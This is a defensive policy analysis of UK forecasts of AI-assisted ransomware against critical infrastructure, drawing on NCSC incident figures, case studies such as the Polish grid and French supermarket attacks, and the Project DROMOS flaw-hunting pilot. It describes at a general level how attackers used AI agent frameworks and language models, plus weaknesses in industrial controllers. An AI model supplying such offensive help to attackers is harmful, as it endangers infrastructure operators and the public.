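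The most prominent victim so far is the European Commission, which detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool, but POLITICO reported that the EU's computer emergency team had identified it as ARTEX. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Some of that disruption occurred because the Commission took services offline as a precaution.

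Regnier knew of no ransom demand and no broad breach of staff data. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the attackers' identity was also unknown. This was the first cyber attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an AP story in Deccan Chronicle. No public evidence shows that the attack was ransomware. The case shows that an attack can interrupt a large organisation's work for more than a week without demanding money.

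Attackers have also hit critical infrastructure, though in the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the nearest American equivalent of the NCSC, reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving the frameworks by November 2026. These affected federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA agreed with the NCSC that attackers were using familiar techniques on familiar flaws, and were reaching more organisations by more routes. It did not identify any of the incidents as ransomware, but they are the strongest evidence that the NCSC's forecast is realistic, because attackers who already have an agent inside an infrastructure company's network need only add rented ransomware.

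Withdrawing the frameworks has not made them unavailable. The Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued one of them, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but other people's copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but researchers have since counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

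The tenfold increase is striking, but the researchers counted 8,427 internet addresses, and one operator can use several. Some of the panels probably belong to defenders and curious students. The count also misses some of the people who matter most, because careful criminals hide their panels. The timing is more informative than the total. By the time somebody takes down a popular free tool, enough people have copies that its use can keep growing.

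In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions took some services offline in late November after finding a cyber incident. The announcement, as Whitehouse quotes it, mentions neither AI nor a ransom. The department is part of central government, a CNI sector, so it would be useful to know what investigators find.

### Why serious incidents fell from 204 to 80

The NCSC's counts up to August 2026 show no surge in attacks that could be due to AI. The figures for the last two years come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and Constantin, and the earliest figures come from the NCSC's 2024 Review.

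| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

A nationally significant incident is one in the upper categories of the NCSC's severity scale. The law firm Slaughter and May said the term covers incidents that caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. The number of these incidents more than doubled in 2025 and then fell by 61%.

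It is not clear why. Less serious incidents rose from 225 to 257 (the second-to-last column minus the last), so a drop in attacker activity cannot be the only explanation. Nor can the NCSC moving some incidents into a lower category, because that would have left the number needing support at 429, and it fell by 92. A combination of the two might explain the figures. The NCSC could also have tightened its criteria both for offering support and for calling an incident nationally significant.

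Nationally significant incidents fell by 124 from 2025 to 2026. In 2025 they made up 48% of the incidents needing support. At that rate, the 337 incidents in 2026 would have included 160 of them. The drop in supported incidents therefore accounts for 44 of the fall, and the halving of the nationally significant share accounts for the other 80.

The unusual year may have been 2025, since 80 is close to the 89 of 2024. Serious incidents can come in clusters. When a product that many large organisations use has a bad flaw, a single group of hackers can cause dozens of incidents in a month, and the next year may have no such flaw. People who took the jump to 204 for the start of a trend were mistaken, and the drop to 80 doesn't show that the country has become safer. The NCSC could settle much of this by publishing the number of incidents in every category for all three years, using the same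 criteria.

Horne's remark in April 2026 about roughly four nationally significant incidents a week was probably based on the previous Review, which would explain why it is so much higher than the new figure of 80 a year, or 1.5 a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) connects the remark to the 204 incidents in that Review, which is 3.9 a week. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gave the same weekly figure when that Review came out. Four a week could not have been the current rate under the definition that later produced 80, because it would have meant about 120 incidents between September and the start of April, half as many again as the NCSC recorded in the whole year.

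Harm can also rise while the count falls. Jaguar Land Rover, the carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack in 2025, and the NCSC thought the attack was one reason the economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter. An attack on infrastructure also need not be nationally significant. Horne counted 200 incidents affecting CNI in the year to May 2026, so many of them must have fallen below that threshold. An AI-powered ransomware attack that fulfilled the forecast might also fall below it, and the figure that newspapers quote would then not include it.

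### Why exploitation did not rise with the number of flaws found

When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the flood of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This only partly supersedes the earlier observation, because AI-assisted attacks can rise without an increase in total attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 break-ins a month and the share involving AI goes from 2% to 10%, AI-assisted break-ins rise fivefold but the total stays the same. Only a rise in the total would show that AI has made the country less safe overall. The Annual Review doesn't show whether the total rose, because the year it covers ended on 31 August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began.

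Delay is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap. Software makers began fixing flaws in record numbers over the summer, but an attacker who learns of a flaw from its patch still has to write an exploit and find victims, who then have to notice the attack. Attackers can move fast when a flaw is valuable enough, though. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit one of the PHP flaws four days before the fix came out. If delay explained the whole gap, attacks using the summer's flaws should have become visible by November, but the attacks that did become visible used older flaws.

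Some attacks go unnoticed. According to Whitehouse, Bulgaria announced in late November that it had expelled intruders who had been in its government networks for five years. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year the Review covers, more than four times the number of attack reports it received. Many of the alerts may have been false alarms or minor infections, but the gap is large enough to include a fair number of real break-ins. This explanation fits espionage better than ransomware, because a gang that wants money has to tell its victim. It also fits the attack frameworks poorly, because they are easy to detect.

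Faster patching could also keep exploited flaws from rising in step with discovered ones. When a software maker uses AI to find and fix a flaw, the flaw adds to Horne's count, but attackers cannot use it against anyone who installs the update. Much of the surge came from makers searching their own products, so many of those discoveries should reduce attacks. Organisations that install updates late do not get this benefit, and each new patch gives attackers another clue to a weakness those organisations still have.

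The best explanation for these cases is that attackers always had enough flaws to exploit. JadePuffer used two known ones. The hackers in Google's report used flaws that already had patches, and the NCSC and CISA saw nothing new in the weaknesses that the frameworks exploited. The Review's finding that 88% of incidents in large organisations began in one of four familiar ways is consistent with this. Some very harmful attacks may not need AI. France blamed Iran for sabotaging refrigeration controllers in more than 700 shops in October, which caused fires and destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros. France's statement, as Whitehouse quotes it, does not mention AI.

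Attackers are short of skilled people with time to look for victims and try one route after another. Cheap agents ease that shortage far more than better flaw-finding does. Exploitation should therefore follow the spread of tools such as ARTEX more closely than the number of patches, and the timing in 2026 roughly fits this. In April, only a few companies had access to the models that could find new flaws. The rise the NCSC reported began in September, with frameworks that anyone could download.

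If that is right, the incidents reported in November support Horne's worry about old weaknesses much more directly than the repair counts in his speech did. They also fit his June forecast that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC rated this "highly likely", while RUSI's summary gives the rating as "likely".

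It is still uncertain whether total exploitation has begun to rise. An increase in the number of organisations reporting successful break-ins would be good evidence that it has. Scans and failed attempts are not good evidence, because an AI agent can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon without breaking in.

### Testing the 2024 forecast of more ransomware

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, and it expected the global ransomware threat to grow. Lindy Cameron, its chief executive at the time, softened this by calling AI's use in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

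The NCSC received fewer reports in the year to August 2026 than in the year to August 2024, so its own totals do not show the increase in volume. But those totals cover every type of attack and depend on who chooses to contact the NCSC, so ransomware could have risen while the total fell.

Other ransomware figures are mixed. In the government's annual survey of cyber security breaches, the share of UK businesses that had suffered a ransomware crime in the previous year rose from under 0.5% in the 2024 edition to 1%, or about 19,000 businesses, in the 2025 edition. The comparison is useful because the interviews for the first edition took place around the time of the forecast and those for the second about a year later. But the survey covers only about 2,000 businesses, so the estimate depends on a small number of victims. Worldwide ransomware payments, however, fell by 35%, from $1.25 billion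 in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis.

The forecast is more accurate about impact, at least for the worst attacks. The retailer Marks and Spencer expected the 2025 ransomware attack on it to cost more than £300 million, according to Slaughter and May. The attackers got in by impersonating somebody, an old method that does not obviously require AI.

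In January 2024 the NCA thought it unlikely that another kind of cyber crime would replace ransomware that year, and none did. The NCA also reported then that criminals had begun to offer AI services to each other, and similar trade has continued since. The British seller whom Anthropic caught in 2025 offered ransomware that AI had helped to write, and the illegal resellers of 2026 sell access to AI models.

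Ransomware probably reached more British businesses after the forecast, and some attacks were extremely costly, but the forecast's claim about AI remains unproven. The documented cases of AI use from the forecast's two years involve dozens of victims, while an estimated 19,000 British businesses were hit by ransomware in a single year. Undiscovered use of AI could explain some of the difference, since few investigators see a criminal's chat records. But the forecast said "almost certainly", which means about 95% or more on the intelligence yardstick, and nothing published since gives an outsider reason to be that confident that AI caused the increase.

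## Which infrastructure is at risk, and from whom

Ransomware gangs mostly attack office computers, but in his November speech Horne wanted business leaders to think about machinery too. ABC News quotes him as saying that technology "underpins the automation of physical processes that are vital to modern life." Only some of his examples clearly belong to one of the UK's thirteen official critical national infrastructure sectors.

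| Process Horne named | Official CNI sector |
|---|---|
| Electricity switching | Energy |
| Sluice gates in water facilities | Water and wastewater |
| Dam operations | Water and wastewater, or energy if the dam generates electricity |
| Manufacturing lines | None in general, though chemicals, defence and food are sectors |
| Heating controls | None in general; a hospital's boilers would come under health |
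| Refrigeration controls | Food in a supermarket, health in a blood bank |

A ransomware attack could therefore halt a carmaker's production and put its suppliers out of business without being the kind of attack the NCSC forecast. Refrigeration is harder to classify. The NIS Regulations leave out food, so a supermarket chain may have no duty under them to secure its freezers, even if many people depend on it.

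### What the NCSC says about each attacker

In April 2026, the NCSC's Richard Horne planned to say that crime such as ransomware was the most prevalent threat to the great majority of organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026). But he also planned to say that hackers linked to foreign governments were now behind most nationally significant attacks.

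Horne's language about China has become stronger. In December 2024 the NCSC called it "a highly sophisticated cyber actor" with a growing ambition to project its influence. By April 2026 Horne was calling it a "peer competitor in cyberspace", according to SC Media's *China emerges as ‘peer competitor in cyberspace,’ UK NCSC head warns* (2026). In the advance text of the November speech, quoted in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Horne repeats the Review's judgement that China is the state best placed to use AI for "operations" against UK infrastructure, and highly likely to want to. "Operations" includes spying, so this is not a prediction that China will cut off the UK's power.

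*UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Review ranks Russia as "the most audacious" threat. Horne accused Russia of sustained attempts to get into UK military networks and of deliberately keeping its cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict. Some of the hackers who support Russia don't work for the state. The NCSC (2023) described a new class of "state-aligned" groups that often sympathised with the invasion of Ukraine and acted out of ideology rather than for money.

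The NCSC thinks groups linked to Iran have shown how cyber operations can cause large-scale, indiscriminate disruption. Horne added that Iran was attacking targets around the world, including the UK and individuals it considers a threat to the regime. The Straits Times notes that all three governments have repeatedly denied such accusations.

These descriptions measure different things, so a water company can't tell from them which attacker to fear most. China may have the best hackers but leave a small waterworks alone for years, while a mediocre gang could attack it next week because a scan found its old server.

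### Spying, sabotage and extortion

Ransomware gangs look for victims that have money and can't tolerate an outage, and they have to reveal themselves after encrypting the files in order to get paid. Spies need to stay hidden, because they lose their access if anybody notices them. An intelligence officer who has got into an electricity company's network may copy its plans and leave, or stay for years.

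States also break in to prepare for sabotage. In his June lecture Horne said adversaries were "prepositioning" throughout British critical infrastructure, meaning they were establishing footholds they could quickly exploit to cause mass disruption in a conflict. His clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign that American officials exposed in US infrastructure. British intelligence has usually been more guarded than Washington about such intrusions, partly for fear of helping the intruders, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026).

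Plans stolen through ordinary espionage could also help an enemy choose where to aim missiles. Horne warned that "kinetic targeting in any conflict tomorrow will be based on intelligence gathered today".

Gangs and states therefore want different things from AI. A gang gains most from trying to break into thousands of organisations with little effort, and it can accept being caught at nearly all of them. A state that wants a hidden foothold in one electricity company gains little from a tool that sets off alarms. The attack frameworks of autumn 2026 were fast but easy to detect, so they suit extortion better than prepositioning.

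Criminals and states still overlap a good deal as attackers. They often use the same neglected flaws, and states have launched ransomware themselves. In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted computers around the world and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. The British government blamed North Korea. A month later came NotPetya, which the government blamed on the Russian military. It displayed a ransom note, so victims could not have known at first that it was sabotage, but it had no working way to restore the data.

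An AI-powered attack like WannaCry would fulfil the NCSC's forecast, because the forecast is not limited to criminals. An AI-powered attack like NotPetya probably would too, because NotPetya came with a ransom demand, even though money was not its makers' real aim.

### Why states account for 75% of incidents

The NCSC forecast ransomware attacks, which criminals usually carry out. But in a June lecture hosted by RUSI, Horne linked states to about 75% of the roughly 200 incidents in critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. The Record and RUSI both date the incidents to the year to May 2026.

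Computer Weekly used a different period, reporting in its headline that hostile states launched 200 attacks "in five months". That is very unlikely to be right, because it would mean 480 incidents a year in infrastructure alone, and the NCSC supported only 337 victims of every kind in the year to August 2026. Computer Weekly also attributed all 200 attacks to states, although the three-quarters linked to states would be 150.

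The high share of incidents linked to states is compatible with the forecast, which depends on the number of ransomware attacks rather than their share of all incidents. If state-linked incidents doubled from 150 to 300 a year while other incidents stayed at 50, the share with no link to a state would fall from 25% to 14%, but a ransomware attack would be just as likely as before.

The 75% also describes only the NCSC's caseload, not all attacks on infrastructure. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and looks for foreign spies, while a ransomware victim may hire a private firm and never contact the NCSC. That would make the states' share look too high. But the NCSC may also miss more intrusions by states than by criminals, because good spies, unlike ransomware gangs, don't announce themselves. Nobody outside the NCSC can tell which error is larger.

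Attribution is also difficult because, according to Horne, the NCSC was "regularly finding and stopping breaches, before their intent becomes clear". Defenders who remove an intruder early may recognise tools or servers that a state has used before, but they haven't seen what the intruder meant to do. Some of these breaches might have ended in a ransom demand.

Criminals did more damage than states in 2025. An interviewee in RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025) said that cybercrime was having the biggest impact on the UK, and that the year's most disruptive attacks, on Marks and Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, were "definitely not" directed or tasked by the Russian state. Horne could agree with this, because a foothold in an electricity company does little visible harm while nobody uses it but might do enormous harm in a war. In April he warned that attackers could hit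 the UK "at scale" if it became involved in an international conflict, according to Newsday. Damage in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to how much the state threat matters, though it is a decent guide to the ransomware threat.

### Poland's energy grid, December 2025

The Review includes a case study of an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The UK and the EU blamed Centre 16, a unit of Russia's FSB security service. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power.

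The attackers hit wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, found that they got into the renewable sites through internet-facing firewalls that allowed remote login without a second proof of identity. They reached the operational technology and damaged controllers, which cut the sites' link to the grid operator, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. The attackers aimed to cause destruction, and nobody reported a ransom demand.

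CERT Polska also suspected, based on the code, that the attackers had used a language model to write one of their data-wiping programs, which they used against a manufacturing company in the same campaign. That would be AI-powered malware only in the modest sense that AI was used to write it. Still, it suggests that a state had found a use for AI in sabotage almost a year before Horne's warning, although its own programmers could surely have written the program.

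The case also shows that espionage can quickly turn into something else. According to the NCSC, the FSB had used a program called Snake to spy for nearly two decades. A company that finds an FSB intruder on its network can't assume the intruder is only spying.

### French supermarkets, October 2026

On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers made refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets defrost. Refrigeration units defrost periodically to melt the ice off their coils, but the food is ruined if this goes on too long. The first reports counted about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 Coopérative U shops (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). France later put the total above 700 and blamed Iran.

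The French broadcaster BFMTV reported that the attackers had targeted older software on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, though Danfoss had not confirmed this. CNA's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) also described the control systems as outdated. If so, the attackers targeted the kind of neglected technology that Horne complained about three weeks later. It was also an attack on operational technology, because the attackers used the controllers to spoil the food and did not need to touch the tills or payroll.

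In 2025 the US agency CISA had already published an advisory about three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. Researchers at the security company Claroty then showed that an attacker could switch off the cooling while the controller kept reporting normal temperatures to staff, and they counted more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet. Martin adds that nobody knew whether the October attackers had used those flaws. False readings would have been worse than what happened, because a manager who sees a puddle throws the food away but may sell it if the controller shows a normal temperature.

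The owner of Intermarché said that Danfoss managed the affected systems and that it would be up to the supplier to file a criminal complaint. Supermarkets often have an outside company monitor their refrigeration remotely. This saves each shop from needing an engineer, but one supplier's mistake can affect hundreds of shops in a night.

It is less clear whether the attacks affected Britain. A Reuters story in The Straits Times refers to attacks on supermarkets "across Europe" but does not name a British chain, and the detailed reports are all about France. British shops with the same controllers and outdated software would have been vulnerable to the same attack. Horne cited the case to warn how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure, not as an attack on the UK.

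No account of the attack mentions a ransom demand or AI. To spoil food in 700 shops, an attacker had to send much the same command 700 times, which an ordinary script can do.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for about five weeks in September and October 2025 after hackers got into its networks. The company shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack, and a modern car factory can't run for long without the computers that order parts and track vehicles. There is no public evidence that the hackers took control of the machines on its production lines, and the company has not published a confirmed account of how they got in.

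In a speech published by the UK government (2026), the security minister compared the damage to hundreds of masked criminals turning up at dealerships, smashing the computers and driving cars off the forecourt. The speech treats the attack as plain crime. The comparison probably understates the harm, because most of the loss came from cars that were never built. Thieves at a dealership would not have left a small door-trim maker hundreds of miles away without orders for a month.

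The company reported £196 million in direct costs, which excludes its suppliers' losses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades the financial severity of attacks on UK organisations, put the cost to the whole economy at about £1.9 billion, nearly ten times as much. Comparisons with the cost of other attacks therefore depend on which figure is used.

The NCSC cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of the country's economic output. On the wider estimate, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone would equal about 13% of that sum, although the two figures were calculated differently and may not be comparable. The £14.7 billion covers all types of attack on all types of organisation, so it does not show the cost of ransomware or of an attack on critical infrastructure. It also counts only organisations'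 losses, which leaves out harm to other people, such as a patient who waits three more months for an operation.

### Synnovis, 2024

In June 2024, Qilin, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, encrypted the systems of Synnovis, a pathology supplier that processes blood tests for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. The attack disrupted the NHS, and the gang later published stolen data. Nobody has publicly confirmed how Qilin got in, and no evidence has emerged that it used AI.

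After the attack on one supplier's computers, hospitals could no longer match patients' blood at the usual speed. Doctors relied more on type O, which is safe for most people. This caused a shortage within days, and the NHS had to appeal for donors. None of this required an attack on medical or industrial equipment. The attack also led to the thousands of postponed appointments and the death mentioned earlier, which makes it the most harmful of these four cases to people, if not to the economy.

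### Which of these cases would count

Even if all four attacks had involved AI-powered malware and had happened within the forecast period, only one would clearly have fulfilled the forecast.

| Case | UK victim in a CNI sector, or its supplier | Demand for payment | OT affected | Would fulfil the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's grid | No, Polish | None reported | Yes | No |
| French supermarkets | No, French | None reported | Yes | No |
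| Jaguar Land Rover | No, carmaking is not a CNI sector | Not confirmed | No public evidence | No |
| Synnovis | Yes, it supplies the NHS | Yes | None reported | Yes |

The first two attacks would not have fulfilled the NCSC's ransomware forecast even if they had happened in Britain. Suppose Russian hackers used an AI agent to cut off electricity to 500,000 people in Yorkshire. This would be the worst cyber attack in British history, but it would not fulfil the forecast if the hackers never asked for money. It might fall under the forecast about states routinely using AI.

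The attack on Marks and Spencer is a more borderline case than the one on Jaguar Land Rover. It was ransomware, and the company sells food, which is a CNI sector. It would pass the test set out earlier, which only requires the victim to provide a service in one of the sectors. But it might well fall short of the official definition, because a department would have to consider the company's systems critical to the nation's food supply, and shoppers have other supermarkets.

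The most likely way for the forecast to come true is therefore a ransomware attack like the one on Synnovis, but with AI used at some stage. The gang would target the office systems of a hospital, a water company or one of their suppliers. The forecast could come true without an attack on physical equipment such as sluice gates or substations.

### Whether AI replaces knowledge of industrial equipment

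Attacks on operational technology have been rarer than attacks on office computers, partly because they need unusual skills. A criminal who knows Windows well may not know how to attack a waterworks, where the controllers use unfamiliar languages and every site is laid out differently. If AI supplies that knowledge, many more people could carry out attacks that only a few states' hackers could before.

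Some of the knowledge is general, such as how a certain make of controller accepts commands. AI can help here, since manufacturers publish manuals and models are good at reading them. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's Cooling Tower range is some evidence of this, though the range is only a small simulation.

Attackers also need knowledge specific to each site. To flood a particular street, for example, an attacker has to know which of 40 valves feeds it. Engineers often keep drawings with this information on the office network, where an intruder can steal them, and a model can search thousands of documents far faster than a person. In one of the extortion cases of 2025, the attacker used Claude for similar work on the victims' financial records. AI should therefore lower this barrier too, but only where the drawings are available and current. At an old waterworks, they may be missing or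 out of date.

A simple calculation suggests that AI would add most to the danger at sites with unusual equipment, which have been protected by the time it takes to learn how that equipment works. If an attacker needs 200 hours to learn how a refrigeration controller works and half an hour to attack each shop that has one, attacking 700 shops takes 550 hours, or about 47 minutes a shop. Mass-produced equipment was therefore already worth attacking in bulk. Seven waterworks with different equipment would take 200 hours each, or 1,400 in all, so the attacker would leave them alone. If AI cut the learning time by nine-tenths, the seven waterworks would take 140 hours.

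Causing physical harm is the hardest part of an attack to learn. A pump can have a mechanical cut-out, such as a float switch, that works whatever the computer commands, and staff can close many valves by hand. An attacker can't easily rehearse on a copy of the plant, and a mistake may warn the operators before any harm is done. Better AI models won't remove these safeguards, but they might help an attacker find a site that lacks a mechanical cut-out.

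Some attackers have succeeded with very little expertise. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in western Norway and let water run for about four hours, reportedly after getting past a weak password on its control panel. Nobody was hurt. Norway later blamed pro-Russian hackers, and by April 2026 authorities in Sweden, Poland and Denmark had also warned of Russia-linked attacks on infrastructure such as power plants and dams, according to Newsday. When an operator's control screen is on the internet, intruders can learn most of what they need from it because every valve is labelled.

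Ransomware gangs have the least need for these skills. They can stop a service by encrypting its office computers, and if they wrecked a turbine, they couldn't offer to restore it once the victim paid. States such as Russia and China already employ specialists, so AI would mainly save them time rather than give them a new ability. The state-aligned groups that the NCSC described in 2023 stand to gain the most, because they have wanted to disrupt infrastructure for years but have mostly lacked the skill. They don't usually ask for money, so their attacks would not count towards the ransomware forecast, however much damage they did.

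## How the risk could be cut, and who should pay

The Annual Review judges that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI transforms cyber security. The NCSC argues, in a passage Martin quotes, that defenders own or run the systems under attack, so they can install monitoring, change how the systems work and decide what counts as normal behaviour, whereas attackers must work with what they find.

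At the water company, for example, staff could create an administrator account that nobody has any reason to use. An attempt to log in to it would reveal an intruder, however skilled. They could also stop office computers from sending commands to the pump controllers, so that an office worker's stolen password wouldn't be enough to turn off a pump. These changes are cheap, and an attacker outside the network can't see them.

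Defenders can also give an AI model things that an attacker would have to steal, such as source code and network plans. Paul Chichester, a senior NCSC official, said the government was using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*.

The NCSC added that the advantage "is not a given" and that defenders need direction and investment to get it. Infrastructure companies often have trouble updating their systems. Nobody makes patches for the 2012 server any more, and a waterworks that stops for maintenance once a year may be able to patch its controllers only then. The French shops whose food spoiled in October could not easily have fixed the problem themselves, because a supplier managed their refrigeration.

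Defenders also "can't use AI in the same way attackers can", according to the summary of NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. A criminal whose agent crashes a server moves on to another victim, but a hospital whose agent does so may have to cancel operations. Hospital staff therefore have to test and supervise the agent, which takes time.

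The advantage will probably be very uneven, too. A large bank can pay engineers to check an AI model's findings overnight, while a small water company may have two people in IT who already know of more flaws than they can fix. The NCSC warned of this divide in its May 2025 assessment. The ransomware forecast could still come true even if most defenders became safer, because it requires only one victim.

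### How fast patching would have to be

An invented example shows how AI could affect an organisation that keeps patching at its old speed. A "flaw-day" is one day on which attackers can exploit one flaw that the organisation has not yet patched. If *N* flaws appear each month, and attackers can exploit each one after *E* days while the organisation patches it after *P* days, the month's flaws produce *N* × (*P* − *E*) flaw-days, or none if the patch comes first.

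| Situation | Flaws a month | Exploited after | Patched after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 days | 30 days | 1,000 flaw-days |
| With AI, same patching | 300 | 5 days | 30 days | 7,500 flaw-days |
| With AI, faster patching | 300 | 5 days | 7 days | 600 flaw-days |

The extra flaws would triple the exposure and the faster exploits would multiply it by 2.5, for a combined factor of 7.5. Patching within a week would more than offset both, which supports the NCSC's view that defenders can stay ahead if they invest.

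But the organisation has to patch very quickly. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. In this example, patching everything in 14 days would leave 2,700 flaw-days, nearly three times the exposure before AI, so Horne was right to call Cyber Essentials certification a starting point.

Average patching times can also hide most of the danger. Suppose the organisation patches 270 of the 300 flaws in three days but takes 43 days to patch the other 30, which are on equipment that is hard to update. Its average is still seven days, but its exposure is 1,140 flaw-days instead of 600, and all 1,140 come from the hard-to-update equipment.

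Unsupported equipment is worse because its exposure keeps growing. If researchers find three new flaws a month in the 2012 server and its maker fixes none of them, it will have 36 open flaws after a year. Those flaws would add about 1,080 flaw-days a month, compared with 600 from everything the company patches within a week. The company would then reduce its exposure more by disconnecting the server than by patching everything else faster.

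The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous, although attackers never use most of them. It also assumes that a patch exists before anyone attacks, but attackers used one of the PHP flaws before it had a patch. It leaves out stolen passwords and phishing, which no patch prevents, and the risk that a hurried patch causes an outage. Flaw-days are also a poor measure of expected damage because a break-in does much less harm when defenders notice it quickly.

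### What the NCSC asks organisations to do

Most of the NCSC's advice would have been familiar ten years ago. Its *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) still calls the fundamentals the best way to repel many commodity attacks, which use common, widely available tools. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in its guidance about flaws that frontier AI discovers. The main measures work at different stages of a ransomware attack.

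| Measure | What it makes harder for the attacker | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Installing updates promptly | Breaking in, or spreading, through a known flaw | Use of stolen passwords |
| Taking systems off the internet | Finding a way in | An intruder who is already inside |
| Limiting administrator access | Spreading, and disabling backups and security software | Flaws that give an intruder administrator rights |
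| Keeping backups out of reach | Forcing the victim to pay to recover files | Publication of stolen data |
| Meeting Cyber Essentials | Most simple break-ins | Loss of files, because it does not require backups |

Taking old equipment off the internet is often the best-value way to protect it. The water company may not be able to afford to replace its server this year, but it could put the server behind a newer gateway that requires a second proof of identity from staff. The old program would keep running, but an AI agent scanning the internet for that version would no longer find it.

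Limiting administrator access is less visible to managers but may matter more once an intruder has got in. The models in AISI's Zero Energy test tried to gain this kind of access. A company can require its administrators to use a separate account on a separate computer, and only for tasks that need administrator access. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's laptop then finds no administrator password to steal.

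Backups help only if the attackers can't delete them and staff have practised restoring them. A company with perfect backups of 2,000 computers still has to rebuild the computers in the right order while its customers wait. It may consider paying the ransom anyway, because a working decryption key might be faster.

The government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The certificate almost certainly accounts for only part of that difference, because organisations that get it are probably more careful in other ways and would have made fewer claims anyway.

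Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, which appears to summarise the New Zealand guidance despite its headline, adds that organisations should assume attackers have already got in. This is sensible if exploits arrive within days, because an organisation that can't patch in time can still check the machines it patched late for signs of an intruder.

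### Project DROMOS

The British government has tested AI on its own systems. It planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government environments. Martin reports that the project found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities" there. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* probably describes the original pilot, although it does not use the name. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the government's technology department.

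Staff met in person every week to search code that government bodies had already published online. The organisers gave them access to frontier models and let each team build its own tools. One team passed the code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line. Another team ran ordinary scanning software first, then used AI to work out whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious attack.

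The teams produced 407 findings in nine organisations in a month. One was in the code of an important digital service. A stranger could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed change to the code, and the service's automation would have run commands hidden in the comment. The stranger might then have stolen passwords or tampered with the code. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Staff already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place.

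The AI companies charged £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff costs. If an engineer paid £50 an hour took two hours to check each finding, figures assumed only for illustration, checking would cost £40,700, about three times as much as the AI. The centre found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, and that each confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual process for fixes. The divide between organisations will therefore probably depend more on who has the staff to check and fix flaws than on who can afford the AI.

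The centre also found that many models scanned code about equally well if people organised the work properly. This helps small water companies that can't get the newest model, but it will also help criminals who can't get it.

Published code was an easy place to start because officials had already checked it for secrets and could show it to an AI company with little further review. The centre plans to move on to code that is not public, which it will have to either trust AI companies with or examine by running models itself. Infrastructure companies have a harder problem, because they buy most of their software and often can't see its code.

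In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave the BBC another total of 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). Some of these may be among the 407 findings or the hundreds from live systems, so adding the three figures together could count some flaws more than once.

### The NERV Centre and Cyber Shield

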